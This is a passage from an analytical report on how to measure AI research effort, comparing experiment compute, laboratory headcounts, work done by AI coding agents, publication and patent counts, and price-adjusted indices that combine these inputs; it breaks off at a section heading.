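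The fall of a fifth depends on both growth rates. If the largest runs grow only fourfold, the number of experiments the laboratory can run stays constant. If customers use a growing share of its computing, the number falls faster. OpenAI's development share fell from about 70% to about half, which would mean that its development capacity grew 3.2-fold in 2025. It could then run 35% fewer frontier-scale experiments if the largest runs grew fivefold.

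On the other hand, Epoch AI has limited data on the training runs of closed models since early 2025, and OpenAI's final runs didn't grow fivefold that year, since GPT-5 probably took less computing than GPT-4.5. Relative to its largest run, OpenAI had enough computing power for many more experiments at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. The industry trend may slow as well. Epoch AI found that the length of training runs has been growing about 1.4-fold a year and may reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, the computing they use would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and the number of experiments that could be run would rise by 12% a year instead of falling.

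The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, in data that begin in January 2025. But OpenAI doesn't publish the experiments' size, and both coding agents and extra computing power could have contributed to the rise.

### Do small experiments predict large-scale results?

Raw computation is the better unit if small experiments reliably show what will work in a large model, because researchers can then keep their experiments small and run more of them. Otherwise, they need frontier-scale experiments, and the count in the last column of the table matters more.

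The best evidence that small experiments can inform work on larger models comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to the computing used to train it. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that it accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth as much.

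Predicting how well a known training recipe will perform is easier than finding the best one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used small experiments to work out how a laboratory should spend a larger training budget, and concluded that most of it should go towards a bigger model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, ran more than 400 experiments and found that the amount of data should grow just as fast as the model. They then trained a model a quarter of the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, using about the same amount of computing, and it performed better. The 2020 experiments had misled the field for two years, though the more careful experiments that corrected the mistake were also fairly small.

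Some improvements barely show up in small models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 at small scale and could explain less than a tenfold gain in training efficiency. An earlier estimate for the period was 22,000-fold. Most of the gain they could eventually account for came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they found little sign that the benefit of many other innovations did. They detected this growing advantage by training models of several sizes and extrapolating, so small experiments can reveal such gains if they cover a range of sizes.

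OpenAI's restrictions on Astra provide a more recent, indirect test. When the company tightened security again in August 2026, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in a week. About 85% of the lost allocation went to other models, so researchers evidently thought experiments on those models were worth running. OpenAI didn't report whether researchers learned as much from them as from experiments on Astra-class models.

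The truth is probably between the two extremes: useful experiments have to grow, but more slowly than the largest runs. If the necessary size grows as the power $a$ of the largest run's size, then in the fourfold and fivefold example the number of useful experiments changes each year by a factor of

$$\frac{4}{5^a}.$$

The number of experiments quadruples each year if $a = 0$, because they can stay the same size, and falls by a fifth if $a = 1$, because they must grow as fast as the largest runs. At $a = 0.5$ it rises by about 80% a year, and it falls only when $a$ exceeds about 0.86. Nobody has measured $a$, and it probably differs between kinds of research. Researchers may be able to see the value of a change to the training data in a small model, while reinforcement learning on a difficult task needs a model that is already good enough to succeed sometimes.

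## How many people are doing AI research?

OpenAI and Anthropic together employ roughly 10,000 people, and most of them probably aren't researchers. Their total staff has grown two- to threefold a year since 2023, but their research staff has probably grown more slowly. Even an exact count of researchers would now miss part of the effort, because AI agents do a growing share of the coding, debugging and monitoring that people used to do.

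### Where headcounts come from

Company filings are the best source, because a company that misleads investors risks legal penalties. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to figures from its registration filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

Most other figures come from journalists with sources inside the companies. In late 2023, Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter from The Information, that OpenAI had 770 staff and Anthropic had 300. *OpenAI*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy on the same site, put OpenAI's staff at roughly 4,500 in March 2026. Epoch AI collects such reports in a public database. It looks for counts of full-time, permanent staff, but warns that companies don't all count staff the same way.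 Staff figures also tend to be older than revenue figures.

Outsiders can also estimate the number of researchers from LinkedIn profiles, job postings or the author lists of papers. Profiles cover many people, but job titles are vague and people forget to update them. Postings describe the staff a company wants, which may differ a lot from its current staff. Author lists identify people who did research, but they leave out anyone whose work the company keeps secret.

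### Staff at the leading laboratories

| Company | Date | Employees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | Pasricha |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | Pasricha |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 4,500 | Palazzolo and colleagues |
| Anthropic | January 2023 | 85 | Pasricha |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | Pasricha |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | about 940 | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | about 5,300 | EconoTimes |

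Anthropic's staff roughly tripled in 2024 and has since grown about 2.7-fold a year. OpenAI's has grown about 2.2-fold a year since late 2023.

The OpenAI number may be out of date. In March, the Financial Times reported that the company planned to grow from about 4,500 people to about 8,000 during the year (cited in Fortune, 2026). Steady hiring would have brought it to about 5,900 by mid-July, but Palazzolo's July update of *OpenAI* still gave roughly 4,500. Either OpenAI was hiring much more slowly than planned or The Information didn't have a newer number.

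A headcount for Google DeepMind isn't directly comparable with these. Many of the salespeople, lawyers and recruiters who support its work are employed elsewhere in Google, whereas OpenAI's total includes their counterparts, so Google DeepMind looks too small next to OpenAI. The headcount also understates Google's research effort because, as Epoch AI points out, a company's AI division can leave out people who do AI research elsewhere in the company.

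Staff costs give a rough idea of the size of the Chinese company Z.ai, which spent $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025. If the average employee cost $150,000 to $300,000 a year, which is only a guess, that would have paid for about 500 to 1,000 people. Anthropic spent about $540 million on personnel in the same six months, when it had perhaps 1,200 employees. On these estimates, the two companies differed much more in staff spending than in headcount.

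### The disagreement over OpenAI

Market-research firms such as LeadIQ and RocketReach also publish staff estimates. Their estimates for OpenAI agreed with press reports until the end of 2023 but have since been about twice as high. The firms don't publish their methods, and nobody has explained the gap. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher numbers.

The two sets of figures imply different growth rates:

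| Source of the later figure | Late 2023 | March 2026 | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press reports | 770 | 4,500 | 5.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Market research, at twice the press figure | 770 | 9,000 | 11.7 times | 2.9 times |

The difference in growth comes entirely from the period when the two counts diverged. Suppose OpenAI had 1,500 employees in mid-2024 by the press count and 3,000 by the market-research count. Both counts then tripled by March 2026. Someone who started in 2024 and used one source throughout would get the right growth rate, even if that source was wrong about the level. The worst mistake is to switch sources partway, because moving from a press figure to a market-research figure would add a doubling that never happened.

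Anthropic's filing allows a partial test of press headcounts. In May 2026, Palazzolo put the company's staff at around 3,000. If headcount grew at a constant rate between the two dates in the filing, Anthropic had about 3,700 people by then, so the press figure was perhaps a fifth too low. That error is meaningful, but much smaller than a factor of two. The press figures for OpenAI are therefore probably closer to the truth, though Anthropic is a different company and may have hired unevenly.

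The higher counts could still contain some information. If the firms rely on online profiles, they may be including contractors, who work for a laboratory without being on its staff. Companies also differ in what they outsource, so the same work can count towards one laboratory's headcount but not another's. In March 2026 xAI was advertising 27 jobs in human data, which includes labelling training examples, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no dedicated openings for labellers.

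### How many of the employees do research?

The filing and press figures don't separate researchers from other staff, so job postings are the best available clue. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) classified the openings on the companies' careers pages in early March. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The share for sales and related work had risen over the previous year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

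These are shares of job openings, and the existing staff probably includes a higher proportion of researchers. A single posting can lead to ten hires or none. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings. Only about 50 of them were in research, so a few postings that each led to several hires could considerably change the research share of new hires.

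Still, the postings allow a rough estimate of how many researchers Anthropic has. Its staff grew by about 4,360 between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If 12% of the additional employees were researchers, that is about 520 people. An unknown number of the original 940 employees were also researchers, so the total would be between 520 and 1,460, or 10% to 28% of the staff. The true number could be higher, because research probably made up a larger share of openings in 2025, before the surge in sales hiring. It could also be higher if engineers who build training systems count as researchers.

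The effect on growth is larger than the effect on the level. If half of Anthropic's 940 employees were researchers in 2024, the same assumptions would mean that research staff roughly doubled while total staff grew 5.6-fold. Total headcount would then greatly overstate the growth in research effort, much as compute spending does when it includes the compute used to serve customers.

### Who counts as a researcher?

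In its September 2026 report, OpenAI used "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work. This is a reasonable way to count the labour that research requires, but it would give a much higher number than a count of people who propose and test new ideas.

Outside the leading laboratories, the number of AI researchers can vary by a factor of thousands depending on the definition. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many people at consultancies could do technical machine-learning research. It found 403 consultancies that offered machine-learning services, with 3.27 million employees in total. Its central estimate was that 1,121 of those employees could do such research, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165.

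To reach that number, two reviewers read 585 LinkedIn résumés and decided whether each person met the definition. Schons and colleagues then tested keyword filters and language models against these decisions, and combined the best of them in a statistical model. The final method identified 79% of the people who met the definition and rejected 92.6% of the others.

Even a small error rate matters a great deal when very few people are researchers. Wrongly accepting 7.4% of 3.27 million people would leave about 242,000 people misclassified as researchers, compared with fewer than 900 researchers correctly identified. A usable estimate therefore needs an assumption about how rare researchers are, and depends heavily on it.

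The same method estimated that Anthropic had nine researchers among 2,000 employees, which Schons and colleagues call implausibly low. The estimate used an assumption suited to consultancies, where qualified people are extremely rare, and relied on keywords without having a language model assess individual résumés. Counting researchers across the whole field would require different assumptions for universities, consultancies and AI laboratories.

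Firm size was also a poor predictor of how many qualified people a firm had. The 20 consultancies with at least 10,000 employees had about 400 in total, and the 284 with fewer than 100 employees had about 170. The method detected no qualified people at nearly a third of the firms. These figures cover only one sector, so they are of little use for estimating the number of AI researchers worldwide. But they show why a claim that a company has thousands of "AI staff" is almost worthless without a definition of the term.

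### Is headcount a good measure?

Unlike spending, headcount doesn't rise when pay does, so it needs no adjustment for wages. EconoTimes found that Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, 5.9 times as much as a year earlier. The company attributed increases in stock awards and cash pay to its larger workforce, but if its headcount grew steadily, it had only about 2.7 times as many people. The cost per person must then have roughly doubled. Stock awards accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total increase in personnel expenses.

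However, a headcount treats every researcher as equally productive. Higher pay may attract better researchers, so some of the extra spending may buy more research. Ability can vary widely. When Schons and colleagues gave eight organisations the same three-day task of writing and testing code to make a language model forget selected information, three scored above 90%, two between 50% and 70%, and three below 50%. The sample is tiny, and it compares organisations instead of individuals. But all eight had passed an application process, so the differences in an unselected group would probably be larger.

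Many engineers also divide their time between research and other work. Someone might test a new training method in the morning and fix a fault in a chatbot in the afternoon. Statisticians usually handle this by counting full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one researcher. A laboratory could apply this rule if it knew how its staff spent their hours, and Chan and colleagues want companies to track researchers' use of time, among other things.

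Headcount also leaves out how much computing power each person can use. OpenAI had about 134 H100-equivalents per employee at the end of 2023. Dividing its capacity at the end of 2025 by the 4,500 employees reported in March 2026 gives about 390, almost three times as many. Estimates of its headcount differ, however, and with 9,000 employees the figure would be only about 190. At Anthropic, the figure rose from about 220 to about 470 during 2025, assuming its headcount grew steadily. Some of these chips serve customers, but a researcher in 2026 can almost certainly run more computation than one in 2023.

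### Research by AI agents

In the summer of 2025, AI agents still could not do the task that Schons and colleagues gave to the eight organisations. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 made eight attempts each, and all 16 attempts scored between 30% and 40%. By September 2026, OpenAI had a system that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

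OpenAI published more detailed results in November. Without human intervention, its agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Better agents may not explain the whole increase, because the mix of tasks also changed. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference. If a researcher delegated equal numbers of each, the average success rate would be 52%. If three-quarters of the tasks were checks, the same agents would average about 66%. Researchers can therefore raise the success rate by learning what to delegate, even if the agents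 don't improve.

The amount of agent activity has grown even faster than the success rate. OpenAI found that median use of its coding agent, Codex, in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Until June, the research organisation's agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and in October they averaged 5.7 workdays per researcher per day.

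Adding these agent workdays to a headcount would be a mistake. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that they measure running time, not human-equivalent productivity. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention, and that very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning.

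Some AI research work has moved from people to agents. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with failed experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. If agents let a laboratory support its researchers with fewer engineers, its headcount could fall while its research effort rises.

Agents may also be contributing more to ideas. In interviews with OpenAI, researchers complained about the agents' judgement and said people had come up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights for pre-training GPT-6.2 Astra.

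Anthropic has also handed more of its research to AI. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of the task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The percentage weights tasks by human working time, but it relies partly on ratings that Claude produced.

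METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, later found that Anthropic's benchmark scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

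### Counting people and agents together

Counting human researchers and AI agents together requires a rate for converting agent work into human work. One way to estimate that rate is to ask researchers how much they value the agents. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. If 60% of the team with agents produces as much as the full team without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.67.

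On that basis, agents add the equivalent of two-thirds of a researcher for every human one. At 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, one agent workday is worth roughly an hour of human work. This estimate may be too high, because a manager who had to cut 40% of a team would presumably keep the most productive people. But the Anthropic researchers polled in March 2026 thought they produced about four times as much with AI, which would add three researchers for every human one. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers could therefore count as having about 1,700 or 4,000, depending on whose opinion one uses.

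A second approach adds up the human time that successful agents replace, then subtracts the time people spend on managing them:

$$L = H + \sum_i n_i s_i h_i - c$$

Here $L$ is total research labour in human hours and $H$ is the hours people spend on research. For each type of task $i$, $n_i$ is the number of tasks people delegate, $s_i$ is the share that agents complete and $h_i$ is the time a person would need. The last term, $c$, is the time people spend writing instructions and checking results.

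Suppose a researcher delegates ten three-hour tasks a week to AI agents and spends half an hour managing each. At March's success rate of 23%, the agents replace 6.9 hours of work and take 5 hours to manage, a net gain of 1.9 hours. At October's 46%, they replace 13.8 hours and the net gain is 8.8 hours. Doubling the success rate therefore more than quadruples the net gain. If managing each task took 45 minutes, delegation in March would have taken more time than it saved.

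This method still has a serious weakness, because people may delegate work that they would never have done themselves. If an agent writes 20 reports nobody needed, the method counts them as replacing many hours of human labour. METR (2026) avoids this problem by measuring results in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, so an agent's improvements can be valued by the labour people would have needed to make them. In preliminary runs costing more than $10,000, agents were competitive with spending on people only up to somewhere between $0 and $3,000. However, most research doesn't have such a clear score, and newer agents may do much better.

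A credible count of research labour that includes AI agents would need records of how people spend their time and of the number and type of tasks they delegate, along with an independent check on which results were useful. It would also need trials comparing similar teams with and without agents, since researchers may misjudge how much the agents help. Because agents run on the same chips as experiments, a laboratory that counts their work as labour would have to subtract the computing they use from its development compute to avoid counting the same effort twice.

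## What do publication counts still measure?

Publication counts still show what academics are working on, but they have become a poor measure of the whole field's research effort. Some counts grew by 6% in a recent year, while others doubled or tripled. Companies also build nearly all the leading models but write only about 11% of AI papers.

### How many AI papers are there?

The broadest count comes from the AI Index, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts AI publications at about 102,000 in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, with growth of only 6.3% in the last year of that period. The count covers English-language computer science papers in OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. Software assigns topics to each paper from information such as its title and abstract.

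Growth has been much faster on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before or instead of formally publishing them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as in September 2024. That total includes physics, mathematics and other fields. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, according to 闻乐 (2026) in the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

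That category is too narrow to cover the field, since machine learning and computer vision have their own categories. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) instead count any paper listed in at least one of eight AI-related categories. Papers in these categories accounted for about 70% of the long-run growth in arXiv's computer science papers.

Submissions to the three big machine-learning conferences have also grown much faster than the AI Index's count:

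| Conference | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | 6,538 | 9,653 | 12,107 | 24,661 | n/a |
| ICLR | n/a | 7,243 | 11,672 | 19,797 | over 60,000 expected |
| NeurIPS (main track) | n/a | 15,671 | 21,575 | n/a | n/a |

The ICML counts come from *Position: The ML Community Must Build an AI-Augmented Peer-Review Ecosystem* (2025), Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* and ICML (2026). A forum user called root posted the 2025 NeurIPS count in *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm* and the 2025 and 2026 ICLR counts in *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*. The forecast for 2027 is from *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026).

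Here an AI paper is any submission to the conference, including the roughly three-quarters that reviewers reject. Small changes in coverage can also change the measured growth rate. NeurIPS had 17,491 submissions in 2024, including its datasets and benchmarks track. Comparing that number with the main track alone in 2025 would give growth of 23% instead of 38%.

The choice of database matters even more. Li and colleagues' figures imply that arXiv received about 152,000 computer science papers of all kinds in 2025, far fewer than the 258,000 AI papers that Stanford HAI counted for 2024. Only about a quarter of the papers Stanford HAI counted came from repositories such as arXiv, and nearly half were in journals. A wider definition would add AI papers in the natural sciences, which grew 26% in 2025 according to United Nations University. But a biologist who uses AI to study proteins usually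 isn't trying to improve AI, so most of those papers don't belong in a measure of AI research effort.

### When papers can stand in for effort

As an output of research, papers can stand in for effort only if the relationship between the two is stable:

$$P = E \times q \times d$$

Here $P$ is the number of public papers, $E$ is research effort, $q$ is the number of papers researchers write per unit of effort, and $d$ is the share of those papers they make public. If $q$ and $d$ stay constant, papers and effort grow at the same rate. For $q$ to stay constant, researchers must keep the same publishing habits and put about as much work into each paper as before. For $d$ to stay constant, laboratories must remain as open as before. All three conditions have held less well since 2022.

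### Laboratories disclose less

Stanford HAI's evidence on secrecy covers "notable" models, which Epoch AI selects by hand for technical advances, historical importance or citations. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. In 2020, models with and without open training code were about equally common. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

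Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, even though training compute has kept rising. The developers of the largest models stopped reporting their counts, so the plateau is not evidence that models stopped growing.

A laboratory could hide the size of its model and still publish its methods, so these figures are only indirect evidence about papers. Citations are more direct evidence: industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024. The numbers are small, and the 2024 list may change as citations accumulate. But industry's best research is unlikely to have shrunk by two-thirds while its spending rose sharply, so secrecy is the likelier explanation.

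### How much do AI writing tools add?

Secrecy lowers paper counts relative to research effort, while AI writing tools raise them by helping each researcher write more papers. The best-known attempt to measure the effect of these tools is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), in which Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints from three sites. They built a detector for AI-written abstracts by comparing abstracts from before 2023 with versions that an OpenAI model had rewritten. They treated an author's first flagged abstract as the point of adoption, then compared the author's output before and after it with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers. On arXiv, adopters went on to post 36.2% more papers. The study excluded core AI fields to keep the AI research boom from distorting the result.

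Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a flaw in the method. An author who posts four papers in a month has four chances of being flagged, so the first flag tends to come in a busy month. The previous month has no flagged papers and tends to be quiet. Comparing later output with that quiet month makes output appear to rise even if nothing has changed. In their simplest model, a detector that flags a tenth of papers at random produces a false rise of about 11%.

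They also replaced the detector with a search for ordinary words such as "data" and "find". This gave an apparent rise of about 45%, close to the 43% in their replication of the original analysis.

Kusumegi and colleagues agreed that the problem was real but said it was too small to explain their result. For authors flagged in 2023, they compared output in the first half of 2024 with output in the first half of 2022, which avoids the quiet month. Output rose by 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector was, though this comparison had no control group. A more cautious test, which included future adopters in the control group, gave an increase of about 7%.

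A range of 7% to 25% is more believable than 36%, but the tools may not have caused the increase. The data also end in June 2024, and today's models can do far more of the work. If the number of papers has doubled and AI tools raised papers per unit of effort by 7%, effort grew by a factor of 1.87. If the tools raised it by 25%, effort grew by a factor of 1.6.

This correction is still needed even though average output per author barely changed. Li and colleagues divided each computer science paper equally among its authors and found that growth in the number of authors explained 98.9% of the growth in arXiv papers between 2022 and 2025. But authors who published in both 2021 and 2025 raised their output by 41%, and the average stayed stable because many new authors contributed only a paper or part of a paper each.

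AI tools may have helped some of those newcomers publish at all. ICLR's organisers warn that people who can't verify a paper's main claims can now generate "paper-shaped objects". The data stop before 2026, and Boboris reports that submissions per author were rising sharply that year.

### Resubmission and slicing

Conferences reject most papers, and authors usually try again elsewhere. If every attempt has a one-in-four chance of acceptance and authors never give up, adding up submissions across conferences counts the average paper four times. A constant multiple wouldn't affect the growth rate, but the multiple rises if authors become more persistent or acceptance rates fall.

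*Science Utopia?* (2026) simulates a research community in which language models play the scientists. By the tenth year, annual submissions were 193 in the baseline, 364 when the population grew, and 489 when the population stayed the same but authors could resubmit rejected papers. The exact numbers matter little because the community is artificial, but they show that submissions can more than double without any new researchers.

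Authors can also divide one project into several papers. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, ICML's programme chairs (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) complain of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme. They say generative AI has made the problem worse.

New submission limits at arXiv and ICLR make the counts harder to compare over time, because submissions could fall without people doing less research. Since October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month, though the total still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The Decoder reports that arXiv also stopped taking computer science reviews and position papers that hadn't passed peer review. ICLR now limits authors to 20 papers each, but fewer than 0.2% of authors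 exceeded that number the year before. It also limits each author to one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. About a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no qualified author, so this second rule could have a much larger effect.

### Do the usual repairs work?

Counting only highly cited papers removes most of the weak ones. However, a list of the top 100 always has 100 papers, so it can compare countries or institutions but can't show growth. A fixed threshold, such as 100 citations, can overstate growth. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) found that the average NeurIPS paper cited about 11 works in 1987 and 61 in 2022. With more papers and longer reference lists, more papers would pass the threshold even if research effort stayed the same.

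Counting authors instead of papers avoids the distortion from researchers splitting their work into more papers, but it hardly changes the result. By Li and colleagues' figures, the number of people publishing computer science papers on arXiv rose from about 156,000 in 2021 to 309,000 in 2025, while the number of papers also roughly doubled. Many of the new authors were already researchers, since about three-quarters of those who joined between 2010 and 2024 had previously published elsewhere.

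Author lists are also unreliable. *Position: Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) reports that one person appeared on 42 submissions to ICLR in 2025, although nobody was first author on more than seven. It argues that limits on submissions mostly lead teams to remove names. Author lists also leave out secret work, so the staff counts described earlier are a better source for the leading laboratories.

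Another option is to give more weight to papers from institutions that do more research. Industry wrote 11.5% of AI papers in 2024 but produced 91.6% of notable models in 2025. For its share of weighted papers to match its share of models, each industry paper would have to count as much as 84 papers from elsewhere. Weights that large would almost entirely determine the result, and a laboratory that published nothing would still score zero.

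Patents cover some commercial work that never appears in papers. Stanford HAI counted 131,121 AI patents granted in 2024, 8.2% more than in 2023. But patent offices apply different standards, and many AI patents are for uses of AI. Examples in its AI Index include a headset display and a system that draws hazard maps. Improvements in those products don't show how much effort goes into finding better AI models.

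Model releases reflect the leading laboratories' work more closely than papers do, but counting them is just as misleading about the amount of effort. The number of notable models rose from 91 in 2022 to 119 in 2023, then fell to 95 in 2025, while OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold from 2023 to 2025. The count also gives every notable model equal weight. Anthropic had seven in 2025, and Z.ai and MiniMax had five between them, but Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the other two combined.

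### Who leads depends on the measure

China leads the United States by some of these measures and trails it by others.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Citations to AI publications, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Citations to AI patents, 2010–2024 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
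| Notable models, 2025 | 35 | 59 |

The model counts come from the web edition of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The downloadable chapter, which uses data from February 2026, lists 30 models for China and 50 for the United States. Epoch AI keeps adding models to its database, which probably explains the difference.

China's lead in publications is less certain than it looks, because the database had no country for 39.3% of the papers, almost four times the gap between the two countries. But missing data can't explain the whole pattern. Chinese institutions publish a lot of research and receive many citations, while American companies release more notable models and publish less about how they made them. Neither the first nor the last row of the table shows which country puts in more effort.

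### What papers show that spending can't

Papers show which ideas researchers are testing, at least for published research, while a laboratory's spending on chips does not. In 2024, about 34,000 AI papers, or 13% of the total, dealt with generative AI, and 53,000 dealt with natural language processing. These categories overlap. About 76% of the papers carry the machine learning label. Stanford HAI's 37% figure for machine learning is its share of all topic labels, not of papers.

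Changes in these shares can show a shift in direction even when AI tools inflate the total, as long as they inflate every topic about equally, but that may no longer be true. ICLR's organisers point to complaints from another conference about "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability", low-quality AI-assisted papers on theory and on how models work internally. If such papers are easier to generate than papers that need large experiments, a topic's share can grow without more effort going into it.

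Papers are also one of the few records of research by people with little computing power. An academic might spend a year working out why a training method fails and use almost no compute. That year would hardly show up in spending data, even though the result could save a laboratory many expensive experiments. Academia produced 68% of AI papers in 2024 but only one notable model in 2025, so a measure based on models or chips would leave out most of its work.

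Publication records can also show which fields new researchers come from. Some of arXiv's new computer science authors had previously published only in other fields, and nearly three-quarters of their earlier work was in engineering or in the life sciences and medicine. The number of these authors grew about three times as fast between 2010 and 2024 as the number of new arXiv authors who already had computer science papers.

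## Can compute and researchers be combined into one measure?

Averaging compute and researchers into one number works well when the two grow at similar rates, because the average's growth rate must lie between theirs. OpenAI's development capacity grew about 3.2-fold in 2025, while its total staff was growing about 2.2-fold a year, so its combined research effort grew by an amount between the two. Deciding what to count as compute is harder. If researchers need experiments as big as the largest training runs, and those runs grew fivefold, OpenAI's research effort may hardly have grown.

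### Effective researchers

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which they call the effective number of researchers. A company that spends $10 million when that wage is $100,000 has 100 effective researchers, whether the money goes to people or equipment. Dividing by the wage removes general pay inflation, but the measure still rises when a company pays more than the going rate for better people.

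Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on R&D in the first half of 2026. If each employee cost at least $100,000 a month, as Hale reported, that money could have paid for at most about 16,000 people, three times the company's staff. The number can exceed the staff because it converts spending on chips into people. The result depends heavily on the wage. METR treats $300,000 a year as a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher, and at that wage Anthropic had about 65,000 effective researchers.

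Using the wrong wage wouldn't affect the growth rate if the wage were always wrong by the same factor. The more serious problem is that most of a laboratory's research budget buys chips, which have been getting cheaper per unit of computing while pay has been rising.

Suppose a laboratory employs 2,000 researchers at $500,000 each and spends $3 billion on compute. Dividing its $4 billion budget by the wage gives 8,000 effective researchers. The next year it keeps the same people but has to double their pay, and the same $3 billion buys 49% more compute, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly improvement. The budget is now $5 billion and the wage is $1 million, which gives 5,000 effective researchers. Measured effort has fallen by 37.5%, although the laboratory has the same number of researchers and more compute.

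Using a wage from the wider economy avoids this fall but creates the opposite error. If that wage rose by 4%, measured effort would rise by 20%, entirely because the laboratory paid its existing staff more.

### Adjusting each input for its own price

The obvious repair is to use a separate price for each input. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define the growth of research effort as

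$$g_R = \sum_i S_i\, g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the growth rate of input $i$ and $S_i$ is its share of research spending. The inputs are human researchers, compute for experiments, and inference for AI systems that do research. Subtracting the average growth of input prices from the growth of spending gives the same answer.

In the example, pay rose from 25% of the budget to 40%, so compute's average share was 67.5%. Staff didn't grow and compute grew by 49%, so effort grew by about 31%, which is a much more sensible result than a fall of 37.5%.

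The weights matter little if the inputs grow at similar rates. OpenAI's compute grew 3.2-fold and its staff 2.2-fold, so effort grew about 2.8-fold if researchers' pay was a third of research spending, and about 2.7-fold if it was half. A mistake about the number of researchers would matter more. Research staff may have grown only 1.5-fold, which is quite possible given how many salespeople the laboratories have hired. In that case, the 2.8-fold estimate would drop to about 2.5-fold.

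Nobody can yet calculate such an index properly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index fits AI research, and they found no data on the share of spending that goes to inference for research. That share is probably changing fast. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months.

The method also assumes that laboratories divide their budgets efficiently, buying chips and hiring people until the last dollar spent on either is equally useful. Each input's share of spending would then equal its contribution to effort at the margin. If good researchers are so scarce that a laboratory can't hire as many as it wants, the share it spends on them understates their importance.

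### When compute grows much faster than staff

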